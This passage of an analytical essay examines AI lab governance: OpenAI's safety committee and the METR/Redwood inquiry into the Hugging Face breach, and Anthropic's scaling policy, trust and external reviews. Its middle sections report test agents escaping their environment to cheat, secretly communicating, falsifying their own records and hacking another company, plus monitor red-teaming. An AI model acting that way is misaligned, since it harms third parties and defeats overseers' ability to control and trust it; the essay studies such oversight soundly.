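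The critics also object to the overlap between the two boards. When they wrote, all ten of the nonprofit's directors except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. By the critics' count, six of the ten have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo, for example, runs Quora, which is a major OpenAI customer through its chatbot platform Poe. The objection is weaker for the committee than for the whole board, because D'Angelo is the only one of the six among the four committee members OpenAI named in 2024. But he, Nakasone and Seligman have duties to both organisations, whose interests could conflict, while Kolter has a duty only to the nonprofit.

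The agreements gave OpenAI a year from the restructuring to find a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI met that deadline some weeks early. On 9 September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board and the SSC. Axios reported in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) that he would be a director of both organisations, but the Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on the corporation's board. The Foundation presented the appointment as building on the commitments made to the attorneys general.

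Christiano knows the work of outside evaluators well. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He then advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he worked on evaluating the most capable models. The committee now has two members who could read a technical report and question it without help. A director is therefore more likely to understand why a tester is alarmed, though the members have no more time than before and still have no staff.

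The OpenAI Foundation says that in his role as a government adviser he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This prevents an obvious conflict of interest, but it also means that a government evaluator with a worrying result about an OpenAI model shouldn't expect to pass it to the SSC through him.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI could soon escape human control with catastrophic and irreversible results, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He said his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can't yet judge the SSC this way, because the only evidence of its two known requests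 for delay is its chair's account.

OpenAI's first annual report on its mission could change this. The attorneys general required the corporation to publish one at least every year, and the first was due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI had not published it by early September. Not For Private Gain asked the company to use the report to explain when and how the committee had delayed models or demanded safeguards, what staff and money the committee has, and how it learned of the safety incidents that came before OpenAI's models breached the AI company Hugging Face in July.

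## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to cheat on the test, and nobody had told them to do this. About 700 agents joined the attack, most of them running on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later and said so publicly on 21 July.

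OpenAI said the SSC was overseeing the company's review of the incident. OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, to examine how the agents had behaved. In their account of how they worked, the investigators describe contact with OpenAI's researchers but none with the committee.

### What METR wanted and what OpenAI agreed to

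METR published its own proposal for such investigations on 28 July, according to its *Updates*, one day before it reached an agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR proposed that AI companies track incidents in which agents act against people's intentions and investigate the worst ones in depth. Outside researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them thoroughly. METR had already documented 44 incidents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a report that May, so it didn't regard the Hugging Face break-in as an isolated event.

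Under the proposal, investigators would first establish which models were involved, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning changed, and whether the agents tried to deceive people or might have done something worse. They would then look for the cause in the models' training and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would remove it. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For a more thorough inquiry, researchers would also remove parts of the training data to see how the models' behaviour changed. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower inquiry could give the public basic facts sooner.

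OpenAI agreed to a narrower inquiry, whose terms appear in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators could answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself encouraged the behaviour. The first six closely resemble questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

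The agreement did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done more harm in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes. METR and Redwood could therefore report what the agents had done, but not how well OpenAI's managers had handled the incident.

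OpenAI also limited the investigation to a narrow period, 26 June to 13 July, and virtually all the data came from 7 July or later. That may be why both Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary of the investigation, give the period as 7 to 13 July. OpenAI told the investigators that it chose the first date because a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems that day, and the last because it was the day of the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The scope excluded both the agents' unauthorized communication during training, which had been going on since May, and their break-ins to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued until 19 July.

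### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was under contract to METR. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

OpenAI first planned a single two-day visit, starting on the evening of 29 July. It gave the investigators about 80 transcripts of what individual agents had done and thought, and about 200 more when they asked for broader data. The full collection of messages between the agents arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions, partly because they didn't know how complete the data was. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a detailed request for more data and said they were willing to publish without it if they could describe the gap. OpenAI chose to go ahead with the existing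 data because assembling the rest would take too long, but invited the investigators back for two days to clear up their questions.

In their second draft, on 7 August, the investigators warned that the transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated their analysis with a larger sample and put the share at roughly 30%. It then collected about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, and invited them back for a third visit. The investigators tested the new collection by tracing 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that had written them, and concluded that it covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

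The extra data changed the findings. The team did not learn until its third visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records. Wijk and colleagues eventually found such falsification in about 7% of the transcripts. A report written after the original two days would have missed it.

The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, because the company had locked the model away after the incident. The team also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask staff for each dataset. The material was far too much for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in about 5% of the attack. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they couldn't rule out that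 it had misled them.

OpenAI's staff seem to have cooperated in good faith. The investigators spoke with nine researchers in some depth and called them forthcoming. But the company decided each time whether to let the investigators return, and if it had refused to after the first visit, they would have had only a weak draft to publish.

### What the investigators could publish

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. It could redact any other information that wasn't already public. To protect its intellectual property, it let them quote only 30 passages of the models' reasoning, although their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100. They paraphrased some of the others.

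OpenAI responded to drafts four times between 2 and 24 August. Some of its comments went beyond confidentiality, and the investigators changed emphasis and tone as well as making corrections. On the first page of the published report, they state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing "important to our conclusions". This assurance is useful because readers can't otherwise tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or something embarrassing. But it covers only what OpenAI removed, not questions the investigators had agreed not to ask.

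The investigators also acknowledged that METR depends on good working relationships with developers, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. This pressure influenced some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although they stand by their substantive claims. Outside evaluators often face such pressure but rarely describe its effect on a particular report.

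OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August. The investigators' work informed the report, but they didn't see it before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

### What the committee is known to have done

OpenAI described the SSC's part in the review several times, but never in much detail. In its first post about the incident, OpenAI (2026) said that the review had "oversight from" the committee, and that it was regularly briefing the committee on strict temporary controls on its research infrastructure and their impact. A spokesperson repeated the statement about oversight three days later, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). On 28 July the company added that it would go over the completed review with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

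By late August that had apparently happened. OpenAI wrote at the end of its technical report that the investigation and the fixes had "been subject to review" through its established safety governance processes, and then described the general duties of the SAG and the SSC. It didn't say what either body had reviewed or whether the directors had asked for changes. Neither the July post nor this passage mentions any finding or order by the committee.

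OpenAI was more specific about management, saying that the teams responding to the incident reported regularly to executive leadership. CrowdStrike, a security company that checked OpenAI's account of the intrusion, was assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers, so its conclusions may well have gone to them first.

The investigators' timeline lists each visit and each exchange of drafts, but no meeting with a director. They write that they sent the drafts to "OpenAI" and don't say who read them. Somebody may have forwarded one to the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, or he may have called METR. But as far as the published evidence shows, the findings went through OpenAI's staff.

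In a letter to Sam Altman on 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked when the committee had learned of the breaches, what role it had played in overseeing the investigation and working with the outside auditors, and whether OpenAI had rejected any of its recommendations. He asked for answers by 24 September. He described the committee by its original, advisory role and didn't ask whether it had given the company any orders.

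### Warnings that stopped with the staff

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble well before the attack. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents in a hacking test. The on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported. After an outage in early July, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the outage had not understood that the agents were communicating with each other or why it mattered.

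These warnings could get lost without anyone suppressing them, because the people who saw the first signs and the people who could have stopped the tests didn't have the same information. An outside evaluator who noticed something similar would have been even further from anyone with authority.

OpenAI accepted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. It is now writing rules on how serious a warning must be before staff escalate it, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. The plan in the technical report covers security staff, safety staff and other response teams, but doesn't specify when anyone must inform the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

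The agreed terms excluded the question of why the warnings failed, so METR and Redwood could not give the directors an independent view of it. OpenAI itself is reviewing that question.

### The training pauses

Since the incident, OpenAI has announced several measures that a safety committee might have ordered, and it has presented them as its own decisions. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. On 18 August it disclosed that it had paused some training for two weeks, the first time it had done so over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on the latest models OpenAI intended to release.

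The Hugging Face incident was only part of the reason for the pause. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident. The company had also concluded that Astra, then unreleased, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under its *Preparedness Framework*, which committed it to pausing development at that level. The framework could therefore explain the pause even if no director had asked for one.

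On 26 August OpenAI added that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. It had also begun to require automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning during training and tests that involve tools. If the monitoring raises a very serious alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI doesn't mention the SSC in this announcement or credit METR or Redwood with prompting any of the measures.

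OpenAI paused again within weeks. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, the company reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

The committee may have pressed for any of these steps in private. It was receiving briefings on the July controls, and its members would almost certainly have known about a halt to the company's main training work. But OpenAI has credited the committee only with oversight and review.

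### How independent the investigation was

Blumenthal argued that OpenAI had "dictated the terms of the audit", citing The New York Times, and had given the investigators data on only one week. He pointed out that other researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written over several weeks by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. He asked whether the company had given METR and Redwood any data about that site, and used the case to argue for his bill to make independent audits mandatory.

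"Dictated" is too strong a word for some of the terms, since most of the questions came from METR's own list and OpenAI twice provided more data when the investigators explained what was missing. The word fits the dates better, because OpenAI defined them and the investigators could not extend them.

A more basic objection is that the investigation needed OpenAI's permission. Two experts quoted by the news site Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so at the company's discretion. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony after serious AI incidents and bring in organisations such as METR to help. Even full cooperation from OpenAI would not resolve this objection, because the next developer might refuse permission.

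The investigators discuss the limits of their work at length in their report, but still say the exercise set an "excellent precedent". Both judgements are reasonable. Without the investigation, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of how its agents behaved, and nobody has pointed to a legal duty in this case that required OpenAI to let outsiders read the agents' reasoning. But a precedent that depends on invitations gives outsiders no right to return or to ask about management.

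Congress has since taken up some of the questions that the terms excluded. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation (Washington Examiner, *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*) and sent Altman 16 questions about the attack and the company's response, with answers due on 1 October (IAPP, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on 30 September.

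METR and Redwood also returned to OpenAI to test its internal system for monitoring misbehaving agents. One employee from each spent three weeks trying to defeat the system and found several new vulnerabilities, according to a summary METR published on 22 October.

### Overseeing an inquiry and hearing from the investigators

A committee can oversee an inquiry without meeting the investigators. It can approve the terms, ask management for progress reports and check that the work is finished. To receive the findings directly, it would need the investigators' own report, and preferably a chance to question them without managers in the room.

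It could have mattered which account of the incident OpenAI's directors relied on, because there were three: the investigators' private report, their redacted public report, and OpenAI's own account. If the directors relied on OpenAI's account, they were relying on the company whose decisions in June and July were in question.

The investigators could also have told the directors things that were awkward to publish, such as where wanting to keep developers cooperative had affected their wording, or which data they had requested but not received. A director who heard on 4 August that the team wanted more transcripts could have told management to supply them. OpenAI's staff supplied them within two weeks anyway, so telling a director would have saved only time in this case.

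It might have made more difference to the investigation's scope. METR and Redwood had agreed not to assess the company's response, and managers had little reason to volunteer for that. The committee could have asked for such an assessment, or commissioned a separate inquiry into why the tests continued after the June alert. The two reports don't show whether the directors approved the seven questions in July or first read them when the investigators published them in August.

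## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and Long-Term Benefit Trust

METR and Redwood could examine the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI's managers invited them. At Anthropic, a body outside management, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), can also request outside review. Since April 2026 it has had the right to request an external review of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which periodically assess the catastrophic risks from the company's models. The trust had not used this right when Anthropic published its August 2026 report, and there is no public sign of a request since. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) make ordinary decisions about risk.

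The rules are in Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears to be the latest. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the first version, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, because a careful developer that stopped alone might leave the lead to careless ones. The policy has fewer fixed limits than before, so more depends on the judgement of whoever approves the company's risk assessments.

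### Two signatures on a Risk Report

The RSO is a member of staff whose duties include approving decisions to develop or release models, checking major contracts against the policy, making sure the work has enough resources, proposing changes to the policy, and interpreting it in unclear cases. The RSO also receives reports that Anthropic has broken the policy. This is a lot of authority for one employee, and Anthropic doesn't specify in the policy who appoints the RSO or what happens if the RSO and the chief executive disagree.

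Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers every model the public can use, plus internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models did. For each danger, the company must describe what its models can do, what safeguards it has and how much risk remains, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

Anthropic's specialists draft the report and other staff criticise it. The company "will usually also" ask trusted outsiders for comments. The report then goes to the chief executive and the RSO, with the internal feedback and any external feedback available by then. The chief executive and RSO decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may do based on it.

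After approving the report, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must promptly send the board and the trust their decision, the report and the internal feedback. This requirement doesn't cover external feedback.

The omission may be an oversight, and the directors will learn of some outside results anyway. A Risk Report has to include tests by external parties where appropriate, and Anthropic has promised to brief the trust regularly on its risk analyses. But if a biosecurity expert wrote to the company that the draft understated a danger, the directors and trustees might never see her criticism, though they would receive the staff's. Anyone at Anthropic could forward her letter, but the policy doesn't require it.

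Anthropic can also launch a model between Risk Reports. If the new model is significantly more capable than those whose risks Anthropic has already analysed publicly, the company must publish an analysis of it. The rules on external review and on informing the board and the trust refer only to Risk Reports, so the trustees may have to rely on their briefings for a launch between reports.

### When the board and the trust must approve

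Anthropic might conclude that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, but want to proceed because competitors have similar models and its own would add little to the danger. The policy calls this a marginal risk analysis. If it plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, two signatures aren't enough, and the board and the trust must each explicitly approve the Risk Report.

This gives the trustees a veto when they are most likely to want one. It is convenient for a company to argue that everyone else is doing the same thing, and in a race between developers it could use that argument to justify almost any release.

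An outside evaluator could even make the veto apply. If she convinced Anthropic that a model was much more dangerous than its staff had thought, the company might no longer be able to call the risk low, and might need the argument about competitors to justify continuing. Anthropic doesn't specify in the policy who decides whether that argument plays a "major role" or a minor one, but interpreting the policy is part of the RSO's job. The trustees could dispute the RSO's reading, though they ordinarily receive the report only after the approval.

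### When Anthropic must hold an external review

In an external review, an outside organisation reads a private version of a Risk Report and publishes a written assessment. Anthropic wants this to become normal practice and describes its current efforts as an experiment. It has committed to holding a review in two situations.

One case is when a report covers "highly capable" models and its public version is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubled speed means two years' progress in one, so if improvements in hardware and methods together normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, the doubled rate would produce an 81-fold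 gain (9 × 9).

In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed this definition. The company no longer counts the threshold as crossed if AI tools only keep progress from slowing down, even if progress would be dramatically slower without them. It said that it wants to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, and that this has been hard to define. The narrower definition makes a compulsory review less likely.

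A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version can't meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The RSO, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each make that finding. At least 200 employees also read the full text and can object if the public version hides too much. But Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, so management could prevent a compulsory review by finding that the model isn't, even if the trustees thought the redactions excessive.

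The other situation is when the trust requests a review, which it can do regardless of how capable the models are or how much Anthropic has redacted. The review can cover the whole report or particular sections, and can be public or private. Anthropic added this right on 29 April 2026, so the policy didn't give it to the trust in 2025, when Apollo Research advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4.

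### Choosing the reviewers

Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting the board and with the trust's approval. The reviewers must have experience in testing for dangerous abilities and know how such tests can mislead, for example when a model behaves well only because it detects signs that it is in training. They should also have reasons to be candid, which rules out a team whose income and reputation depend entirely on AI developers inviting it back.

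The reviewing organisation, the people who do the review, and anyone above them in the organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them also must not have a family or romantic relationship with anyone at Anthropic, or share a home with an employee.

These rules still allow close ties. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the standard that accountants have to meet. METR's candour about these ties counts in its favour, and few organisations have the expertise to replace it. But the trustees don't have to approve the most familiar organisation, and could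 insist on a second reviewer from outside this social circle.

Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A review requested by the trust partly addresses this objection, because Anthropic would break its own policy by refusing the review.

The reviewers' copy of the report should be almost complete. Anthropic may remove only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, judge the redactions in the public version, and recommend ways to reduce the risks. They may not reveal confidential information, but are otherwise free to publish criticism, including of how Anthropic treated them during the review. Confidentiality can still remove a lot of evidence. In METR's related *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*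 (November 2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The directors and trustees see a public review at the same time as everyone else. The policy doesn't provide for them to meet the reviewers or specify who receives a private review, though presumably the trust would receive one it had requested. The trustees do know which reviewers they have approved and can call them. This is closer to a direct route than anything in OpenAI's published rules, but it begins with the trust, and the policy gives an evaluator who is alarmed by a test result no way to start a review herself.

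### Why a review can come too late

The timetable allows Anthropic to act before a reviewer has finished. The company shares the report with reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving it.

In a hypothetical case, the chief executive and the RSO approve a Risk Report on 1 March 2027 and, relying on it, let an internal model run long research projects unsupervised from the next day. The table shows how long the outside assessment could take if Anthropic had arranged it in advance, and if the trust asked for it only after reading the report.

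| Date in 2027 | Review arranged in advance | Trust asks after reading the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Chief executive and RSO approve the report | Chief executive and RSO approve the report |
| 3 March | Board and trust receive it | Board and trust receive it |
| 10 March | Reviewer receives it | No request yet |
| 17 March | Reviewer at work | Trustees meet and request a review |
| 31 March | Reviewer at work | Reviewer, now approved, receives the report |
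| 9 April | Review due | Reviewer at work |
| 30 April | Review already public | Review due |

On 9 April the reviewer reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring only on short tasks, so the evidence doesn't support letting the model work unsupervised for days. By then the model has already done so for more than five weeks. If the trustees asked later, the same criticism would come 60 days after the approval. The evidence could be even older, because a Risk Report may describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication.

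The later request doesn't fit the policy's timetable, because the trustees first see the final report after the approval, and the week for sharing it with reviewers has passed by the time they meet. They could instead ask before the report is finished, since their briefings should tell them roughly what to expect. If Anthropic needed their approval because it relied on an argument about competitors, they could also withhold approval until they had read the review.

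Anthropic acknowledges this timing problem and says it will try to work towards completing external reviews before the board and the trust consider a report. It says it may later require this. For now, the policy doesn't oblige the company to suspend a decision while a reviewer works, or to reopen it if the reviewer disagrees.

A late review can still be useful. Anthropic could stop the internal model on 9 April and lose only some research time. Withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses had built into their products would be much harder.

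### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covered the company's models as of 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* both state that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could request a review and had not done so. Mowshowitz wrote that if he were a trustee, he would request one at least for the next report.

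Anthropic reported in its own assessment of its models that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. By that assessment, a review wasn't required, and only the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have forced the company to hold one.

The report described a gap in the automated filters that Anthropic uses to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging, so the company's normal checks could not have found the exchanges.

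Anthropic then had its model Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Nearly two-thirds came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world danger, but it now thinks other such gaps are more likely to exist.

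Anthropic's previous Risk Report, from February 2026, missed the problem because staff had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has since changed its rating of the February risk from very low to low. An external reviewer might have missed the problem too, because the report did not cover the platforms and so contained no false statement about them. To find the gap, the reviewer would have had to ask engineers which traffic the filters didn't reach, but the policy says only that Anthropic expects to spend some time answering follow-up questions.

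In April 2026 an outsider alerted Anthropic to a second failure, involving contractors at its data-labelling vendors. A few of them had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and had used models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which was exposed for about two weeks without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Staff had the authority to fix it themselves, and going through the board would only have delayed them.

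The overall rating was more of a judgement call. Anthropic raised its estimate from very low to low for the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. It cited recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, but said its own arguments probably still supported a rating of very low. Senior people in the company had argued on both sides.

That last detail comes from a review that Anthropic asked Claude to write. Claude had access to internal documents, code and staff messages, and took 24 minutes. It wrote that part of the report was more reassuring than the evidence justified. It also criticised Anthropic for completely redacting an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the models' alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them alongside the report, but did not first make the changes it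 agreed would have been worthwhile.

This was unusually open, but Claude is Anthropic's own product and was reviewing an assessment of Claude models, a conflict of interest that Claude itself pointed out. An external reviewer with the private report could have told the public whether the redacted incident changed the overall assessment. The trustees could have requested a review of the redacted section alone.

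The trustees may have had good reasons not to use this right. It was less than four months old, and Anthropic was already working with METR on reviews of its Risk Reports, so a formal request may have seemed unnecessary. On 5 November, 83 days after the August Risk Report, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR describes the work as part of a larger assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, which leaves open whether the trust was involved. The trustees may also have requested a private review since August without the request becoming public.

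### Reporting a breach of the policy

Anthropic also has a formal channel for complaints that it isn't following the RSP. "Anthropic staff" may use it, anonymously or by name. They can choose who receives the complaint, and the options include the RSO and at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO's conduct, the options must include a board member.

Other complaints take longer to reach the directors. The company investigates first, and the board receives a quarterly update on all reports of potential breaches, including unsubstantiated ones. If the company finds that a report is true and involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly. The directors could therefore wait up to three months to hear of a dismissed complaint, but management can't keep it from them indefinitely. The policy doesn't list the trust among the recipients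 of these updates.

Anthropic doesn't define "staff". A contractor who works in its offices every day might count, but someone who rates answers for an outside vendor probably doesn't. Yet those raters could have been the first to notice that the biological filters were off. The policy's promise not to use non-disparagement clauses to silence safety concerns covers current and former employees and job candidates, but not contractors or evaluators.

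In 2024 an Anthropic employee wrote in an online discussion that the link for reporting breaches was publicly accessible. The current policy mentions no public link. If the form is still open, an outside evaluator could submit a report and cite Anthropic's general promise to investigate reports. Anthropic also promises not to retaliate against people who report breaches, but this would give her little protection, because if Anthropic didn't invite her to test its next model, she would find it hard to prove that this was retaliation.

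The channel also covers only breaches of the policy. A tester who finds a dangerous model, such as the one in the earlier invented case that switches off the program recording its actions, could not report it through this channel if Anthropic had followed the policy.

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). This access doesn't automatically give the team an employee's right to file a complaint. Anthropic could settle the question by adding "and embedded evaluators" to the policy. In the same update, Anthropic named SecureBio and Accenture as other evaluators it was working with.

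About once a year, an outside firm is also supposed to check whether Anthropic has followed the RSP's main procedures. The firm could find out, for instance, whether the board received its quarterly updates, but it isn't supposed to judge whether the company's decisions were right.

### What the trust controls

The trust's main power is to elect a majority of Anthropic's directors. In October 2026, as Anthropic prepared to list its shares on the stock market, it published documents describing how the company is controlled. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in the Fortune article *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the trust elects these directors through a single special share, which pays nothing and doesn't expire.

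Another single share belongs to a holding company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else shareholders decide, including the election of the remaining directors, however many shares public shareholders buy. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

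The trust has five seats and had four trustees in late October 2026. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had joined the trust. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist and a member of a group that advises the US government on national security, joined in October. The trustees hold no equity in Anthropic.

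Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, joined the trust in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). He later became Anthropic's head of global affairs and had to leave the trust first. Anthropic said the trust would choose his successor itself. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient with the company as a trustee. But trustees who can see a senior post at Anthropic as a possible next step may find it harder to confront its managers, and the policy's strict conflict-of-interest rules are for external reviewers.

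### Is the trust too weak?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the listing documents that the founders will largely run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

The founders' 50.1% of the vote matters less in an ordinary safety dispute than it might seem, because managers, not shareholders, decide whether to release a model. Directors supervise those managers, and the trust elects most of the directors. A founder couldn't launch a model over a determined board's objections just by using the special share. The founders would have to challenge the trust itself, and on Mowshowitz's reading they would need the support of employees, at least 200 of whom would have read the full Risk Report.

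An outside evaluator may find a problem only days before a model launch, and the trust's power to elect directors takes far longer to change the board. The trust can't order a delay under the RSP, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can order one under OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general. Anthropic's trust can refuse approval when the company relies on the argument about competitors, but otherwise it has to persuade the directors it elected.

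Mowshowitz's point about expertise is harder to answer. None of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety, whereas two members of OpenAI's committee know the technical field well. Stubbs could probably question a difficult scientific report without help, and the others have long experience of institutions under pressure. But if the trustees read that a model may have recognised a test and changed its behaviour, they would need someone to explain how much that weakens the result. If they ask Anthropic's staff, they will be in the position of the director who asked OpenAI's staff about Nathan Labenz. They can avoid this by requesting an external review and approving the reviewer.

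Anthropic's defenders can also point out that the company is much better protected from its investors than most. Public shareholders who wanted faster releases could not outvote the founders or replace the directors the trust elected. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that the "real test" of such a company comes when the public benefit becomes costly (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). Other experts in the same report said the structure leaves Anthropic wide freedom to decide how to measure its benefit to society. An external reviewer chosen with the trust's approval could give the directors a measure of risk that did not come from management.

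The trustees can also address the public. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, ends with a commentary from them. In a future commentary, they could say whether they had considered requesting a review and, if they decided against it, why.

The right to request a review depends on the RSP, a voluntary policy that Anthropic has already changed four times since February. The chief executive and the RSO can propose removing the right, but the company must consult the trust and the board must approve the change. The trust chose most of the board's members.

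## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR published three reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments between October 2025 and May 2026, all begun before the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) had the right to request one. Each time, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating but criticised the evidence for it. Anthropic revised the first two reports in response. There is no public record of the board or the LTBT responding to any of the reviews, or receiving one before publication.

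The first two reviews dealt with sabotage, in which a model, unprompted, uses its access inside an organisation to do something that contributes to a later catastrophe. For example, it might plant a hidden weakness in code or spoil the results of safety research. The third review dealt with models that could automate research.

| | October 2025 pilot | Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage review | Automated research review |
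|---|---|---|---|
| Official start | 20 August 2025 | 11 February 2026 | 6 March 2026 |
| Publication | 28 October 2025 | 12 March 2026 | 8 May 2026 |
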